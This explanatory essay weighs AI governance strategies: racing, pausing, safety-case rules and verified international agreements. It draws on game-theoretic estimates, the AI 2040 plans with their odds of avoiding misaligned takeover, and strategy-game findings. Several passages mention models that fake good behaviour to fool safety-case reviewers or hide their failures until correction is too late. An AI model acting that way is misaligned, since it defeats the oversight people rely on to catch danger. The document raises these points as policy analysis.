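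Two countries can also agree to pause together, but the agreement weakens over time. Their stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can reach the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's example, this would take 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. With the level of inspection both countries are willing to pay for, the other side needs about seven months to make cheating unattractive, so the agreement can last about 19 months. Doing verified safety research together extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of inspection extends it to 32. If inspection costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement can't start at all. These durations also depend on assumed payoffs, but even the longest is less than half the 69 months that the common rule would take, and well short of Plan A's five-year pause.

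## Which posture suits which circumstances, and can a developer switch?

Gan's results depend heavily on the level of danger, the length of the takeoff and the cost of inspection, so no posture is best in all circumstances. A developer or government has to judge which circumstances it faces, and whether it could change course if it judged wrongly.

### How hard alignment is, and how soon AI arrives

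*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which Corin Katzke wrote with colleagues, compares three strategies for governing AI that could do any remote worker's job:

- Under cooperative development, many developers work under national and international rules. The trustworthy ones try to stay ahead for long enough to build defences before dangerous systems spread.
- Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of the leading companies and races to a dominant position.
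- Under a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop development above some level of capability until they can resume safely.

The best strategy depends on how soon such AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Alignment counts as easy if today's training methods are enough, moderate if it needs techniques that are still experimental, and very hard if it needs a fundamentally new approach or is impossible.

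| Time until such AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely short | Possibly a moratorium | Possibly a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium, at least for the first ten years or so |
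| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If alignment is easy but time is short, the main danger is misuse, which one strong project could contain. If alignment is very hard, nobody can control the result, so it doesn't matter who wins. If there are more than 20 years, ordinary regulation and research have time to work, even on hard problems.

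The ranking assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no initial preference among them. Katzke and his colleagues think cooperative development would be the easiest to bring about and a moratorium the hardest.

They also treat the arrival date as fixed, although several policies in this debate are meant to slow AI down. A common rule that delayed advanced AI's arrival from two years away to ten would put the world in a lower row of the table, where cooperation works better. Someone who expects advanced AI soon therefore needn't give up on cooperation, provided the parties agree on the pace first.

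These strategies only partly match the three postures. Strategic advantage is a sprint by a state, and the typology doesn't cover a company that sprints on its own. A moratorium is a common rule that halts development. Cooperative development combines safety cases with an open coalition, but its aim of keeping trustworthy developers ahead conflicts with Plan A, which lets everyone catch up.

The safety case doesn't fit in a single column. Katzke and his colleagues count SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, as a cooperative policy, but add that it would have amounted to a moratorium if developers couldn't show that their models were safe. A rule that requires a safety case is mild regulation if alignment is easy and a ban if alignment is impossible, without anyone having to rewrite it. That is a strong reason to choose such a rule when nobody knows how hard alignment will be. But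 the rule works only if reviewers can recognise a bad safety case, and if alignment is at least moderately difficult, they may face models that fake good behaviour.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The size of the lead, and whether rivals can check each other, matter more in *AI 2040*. Besides its recommended Plan A, the scenario sketches four other courses that an American president might take around 2029. Kokotajlo described them to 80,000 Hours:

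- **Plan D**, for "do nothing" or "default", lets the companies race one another and China as fast as they can. They put AIs in charge of research and work with the government on new weapons.
- **Plan C**, "burn the lead", also races China but spends part of the American lead on regulation and guardrails. These can slow development by only a few months, or China wins.
- **Plan B** does the same and also sabotages Chinese AI to make the lead longer.
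- **Plan S**, "shut it all down", stops frontier development through an international deal.

In the scenario's stories of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify US compliance with a deal. Plans A and S are available only to governments that will accept inspection.

Hamamoto sets out the estimates that accompany the scenario. Eli Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding takeover by a misaligned AI for a plan that starts in early 2029. The odds that each plan happens are given as the range of estimates from five of the six authors. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation.

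| Plan | Nearest posture | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open coalition | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | None | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Safety case backed by law | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Sprint, then a short pause | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Sprint | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The authors don't give Plan S separate odds. Kokotajlo's higher figure for Plan A, 5 to 20 percent, includes anything similar to it.

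All five think Plan D is the most likely. Lifland estimates that moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would add 47 percentage points to the chance of avoiding takeover, while moving it to C+ would add 20. A campaigner choosing between them should work for C+ only if it were at least 2.4 times as easy to bring about. The authors consider C+ roughly twice as likely as Plan A, so the choice is close. Domestic regulation would probably be the better place to start if it also made a later deal with China easier.

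People who worked on the same document for a year still disagree about how dangerous Plan C is. Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 70 percent, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20 percent. Greenblatt (2025) sorted an earlier version of these plans mainly by the time available for safety work. His Plan A had ten years, his Plan B one to three years, and his Plan C whatever time the leading company could get from a lead of two to nine months. He put the risk of takeover under Plan A at only 7 percent, while Lifland later put it at 28 percent.

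The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. Plan S would let people keep using existing models but make research into better algorithms illegal. It is simpler than Plan A, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch it. The authors still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown deal to collapse within a decade or so, and the race would then restart with less safety progress made. Plan S is probably the better choice if the deal would last or if alignment will take several decades.

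Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable when someone thinks through how to carry them out. That is a good reason to write a plan as a scenario. But Plan A got a detailed, year-by-year story, while its competitors got short sketches that end badly. Someone who believed in Plan C could surely write a better version of it.

### What players did in strategy games

Players in the role-playing game Intelligence Rising have had to choose between speed, safety and cooperation. Four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies, compete to develop advanced AI. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among possible technologies and takes up to two policy actions. Each team commits to its moves without knowing the others', and a facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

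*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Races made the simulated world less stable. International agreements appeared repeatedly, but players had trouble making them robust. Company and government teams struggled to reconcile their interests, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity was also critical, which counts against any plan to sprint now and use up the lead later, because theft can erase the lead before then.

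The evidence has serious limits. The lessons come from a structured interview with three senior facilitators, which is weaker evidence than an analysis of every move. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its designers had reason to make racing look dangerous. It also starts from a race, and players risk nothing real by continuing it. Its rules may also make agreements fragile, since teams move simultaneously and one that cheats gets a whole turn before anyone can respond.

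The games are still useful for finding problems that a formal model leaves out. For instance, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm can see exactly what the other has, whereas players in the games have to negotiate without knowing. But the games are not a reliable basis for estimating how often a real agreement would fail.

### A three-month lead under low and high hazard

A developer that is three months ahead of its only rival can keep sprinting, or it can spend three months on safety work and let the rival catch up. If each can verify that the other is waiting, both can wait for three months and the developer keeps its lead.

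The example uses these assumptions, some invented and some from Gan's model:

- Reaching the next milestone carries a cumulative hazard of 0.06 for each developer in the low case and 0.8 in the high case. Those are chances of catastrophe of about 6 and 55 percent.
- Three months of safety work removes 15 percent of a developer's own hazard, after allowing for the danger from existing systems in the meantime.
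- Giving up the lead costs the developer about 7 percent of its expected earnings, which is what Gan's figures for the prize imply with two companies. If both wait, the delay costs 0.75 percent.

The table shows the combined risk from both developers, and the leader's expected earnings on a scale where sprinting is worth 100.

| Choice | Low hazard: risk | Low hazard: earnings | High hazard: risk | High hazard: earnings |
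|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sprint | 11.3% | 100 | 79.8% | 100 |
| Leader waits alone | 10.5% | 94 | 77.2% | 105 |
| Both wait | 9.7% | 101 | 74.3% | 126 |

When the hazard is low, the leader loses money by waiting alone but gains slightly if both developers wait. When the hazard is high, it should wait whatever its rival does. Waiting alone becomes profitable when each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is above about 38 percent, while waiting together becomes profitable at about 2.5 percent. Between those levels, the leader's best choice depends on whether it can check that its rival is waiting too.

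A real developer wouldn't know which case it was in. If it thought the two equally likely, waiting alone would lower its expected earnings by 4 percent, and waiting together would raise them by 6 percent. It would have to be about 85 percent sure that the hazard was high before it gained by waiting alone. This is because a company earns most of its expected income in the world where AI turns out to be fairly safe, so it gives that world more weight than its own beliefs justify, which a government that counted lives would not do.

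The timing of the three months also matters. If near-expert AIs helped with the research and the same three months removed half the hazard, waiting alone would be worthwhile at about 14 percent instead of 38. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months could be enough. He expects that developers will have to stop and restart several times, and a capable model might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. In the high case, the risk stays above 74 percent even if both developers wait, so the common rule would need to be much longer.

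### Sprinting first and slowing down later

A developer that plans to sprint now and slow down later has to prepare for the slowdown while it is still sprinting. It needs a stopping condition set in advance, someone with the authority to enforce it, and enough security to stop a rival from stealing the lead. Its contracts also have to let it survive lower growth, and most of Anthropic's large commitments for computing power would make that difficult. If it wants its rival to slow down too, inspectors need equipment that would take a year or two to get ready.

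Katzke and his colleagues consider strategic advantage, their counterpart to the sprint, the hardest of their three strategies to leave, because an arms race destroys the trust that cooperation requires. Cooperative development is the easiest to leave, since governments can gradually tighten controls until they amount to a moratorium. They add that racing too early is especially wasteful, because it provokes rivals long before anyone can gain a decisive advantage.

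In *AI 2040*'s Plan C scenario, the leading American company reluctantly pauses when it is about to fully automate its research. Competitors catch up, China gets closer, and the race resumes after the companies tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead. The scenario is fictional, but a real developer would face the same temptation to resume.

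A late slowdown also starts with more chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate that 80,000 Hours cites, global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow 11-fold in two more years and more than 100-fold in four, so a race that restarted after a failed agreement would be much faster.

Slowing down first and sprinting later is technically easier than the reverse, since the chips and researchers are still there. Slowing down first is therefore a better choice for a developer unsure about the danger. If it waits unnecessarily, it loses money and perhaps its place at the front, but if it sprints into a real danger, it may have no chance to correct the mistake.

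### From one company's safety case to a common rule

A company's safety case can become a common rule only if others can apply the same test, so the company must publish its criteria and let outsiders judge the evidence. A law must then bind every frontier developer in the country at about the same time. Katzke and his colleagues warn that a slowdown that mainly restrains the most careful developers could be much worse than none, because those developers would lose the lead that was supposed to protect everyone.

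It also helps if the rule limits something inspectors can count. Hamamoto describes two simpler limits that the AI Futures Project has proposed besides its cap on risk. One would make companies use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work that outsiders can see, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. With 5 percent, Gan's formula gives a takeoff of 33 months instead of 18. The other would let companies automate their research only with older models, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That wait is three to four times as long as the one Amodei suggests.

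Kokotajlo made a milder proposal to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He cited estimates that the leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10 percent. In Gan's model, a 10 percent limit on all three companies gives a takeoff of 28 months and lowers the risk from 75 to 52 percent.

Limits on chips are crude, because a company could comply with them and still train a dangerous model that a good safety case would catch. But a foreign inspector can check them more easily than a safety case, so a rule meant to spread from one country to another probably needs both, with the limit on chips coming first.

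Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate at home first, but his plan depends on that regulation slowing China too. If it didn't slow China enough, the American lead would shrink, and companies would press Congress to repeal the rule. The domestic rule therefore has to leave some time for negotiation before the lead runs out.

A company can also move away from caution quickly. Anthropic needed no one's permission to drop its pledge to pause. A common rule is harder to abandon because its members have to change it together. This is an advantage if the rule is sound, but a serious drawback if it isn't.

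### Keeping options open

If switching postures is difficult, one option is to prepare for several before choosing. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well. Governments would spend almost without limit on expert staff, better information about AI companies, and flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock argue that the chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify paying for a measure even if it had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing.

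They argue against waiting because building institutions takes years. A government that starts hiring only when the danger is obvious will be too late, and may then regulate badly in a panic. They also argue against strict rules now, because governments are poor at predicting technology and laws are hard to change once companies and officials have adapted to them. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made almost obsolete. A speed limit based on perplexity could become outdated in the same way.

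The strategy would cost little if progress stalled. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes one in which capabilities stop improving and money for new data centres runs out. A government that had prepared for further progress would have wasted some taxpayers' money, while a company that had sprinted would be left with huge bills for computing power.

People with very different aims recommend similar first steps. The AI Futures Project, which wants a long slowdown, asks for more transparency, more AI experts in government, and ways to track chips and verify agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt that might last decades, but its first step is also to build capacity, in this case an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty imposing such a halt and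 think it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, yet a government that followed their advice would be better able to carry one out.

Some options close while the government prepares, because companies sign contracts, build data centres and release model weights that nobody can recall. In Gan's calibration, the most dangerous part of a full-speed takeoff lasts about three months, which is too short to pass a law and hire people to enforce it. The government would have to decide beforehand what evidence would trigger a limit and who could impose it. A trigger that a company might reach would have to slow that company down, although Winter and Bullock argue that their approach would barely affect innovation.

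A coalition can also order its steps by how easily they can be reversed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that uncertainty about the right policy favours plans that people can amend, which counts against total research transparency, since nobody can take back a published algorithm. A coalition unsure of its members could begin with inspections and a limit on chips, and publish the most sensitive methods only after the deal had lasted a few years. The delay would slow the safety research that publication is meant to help.
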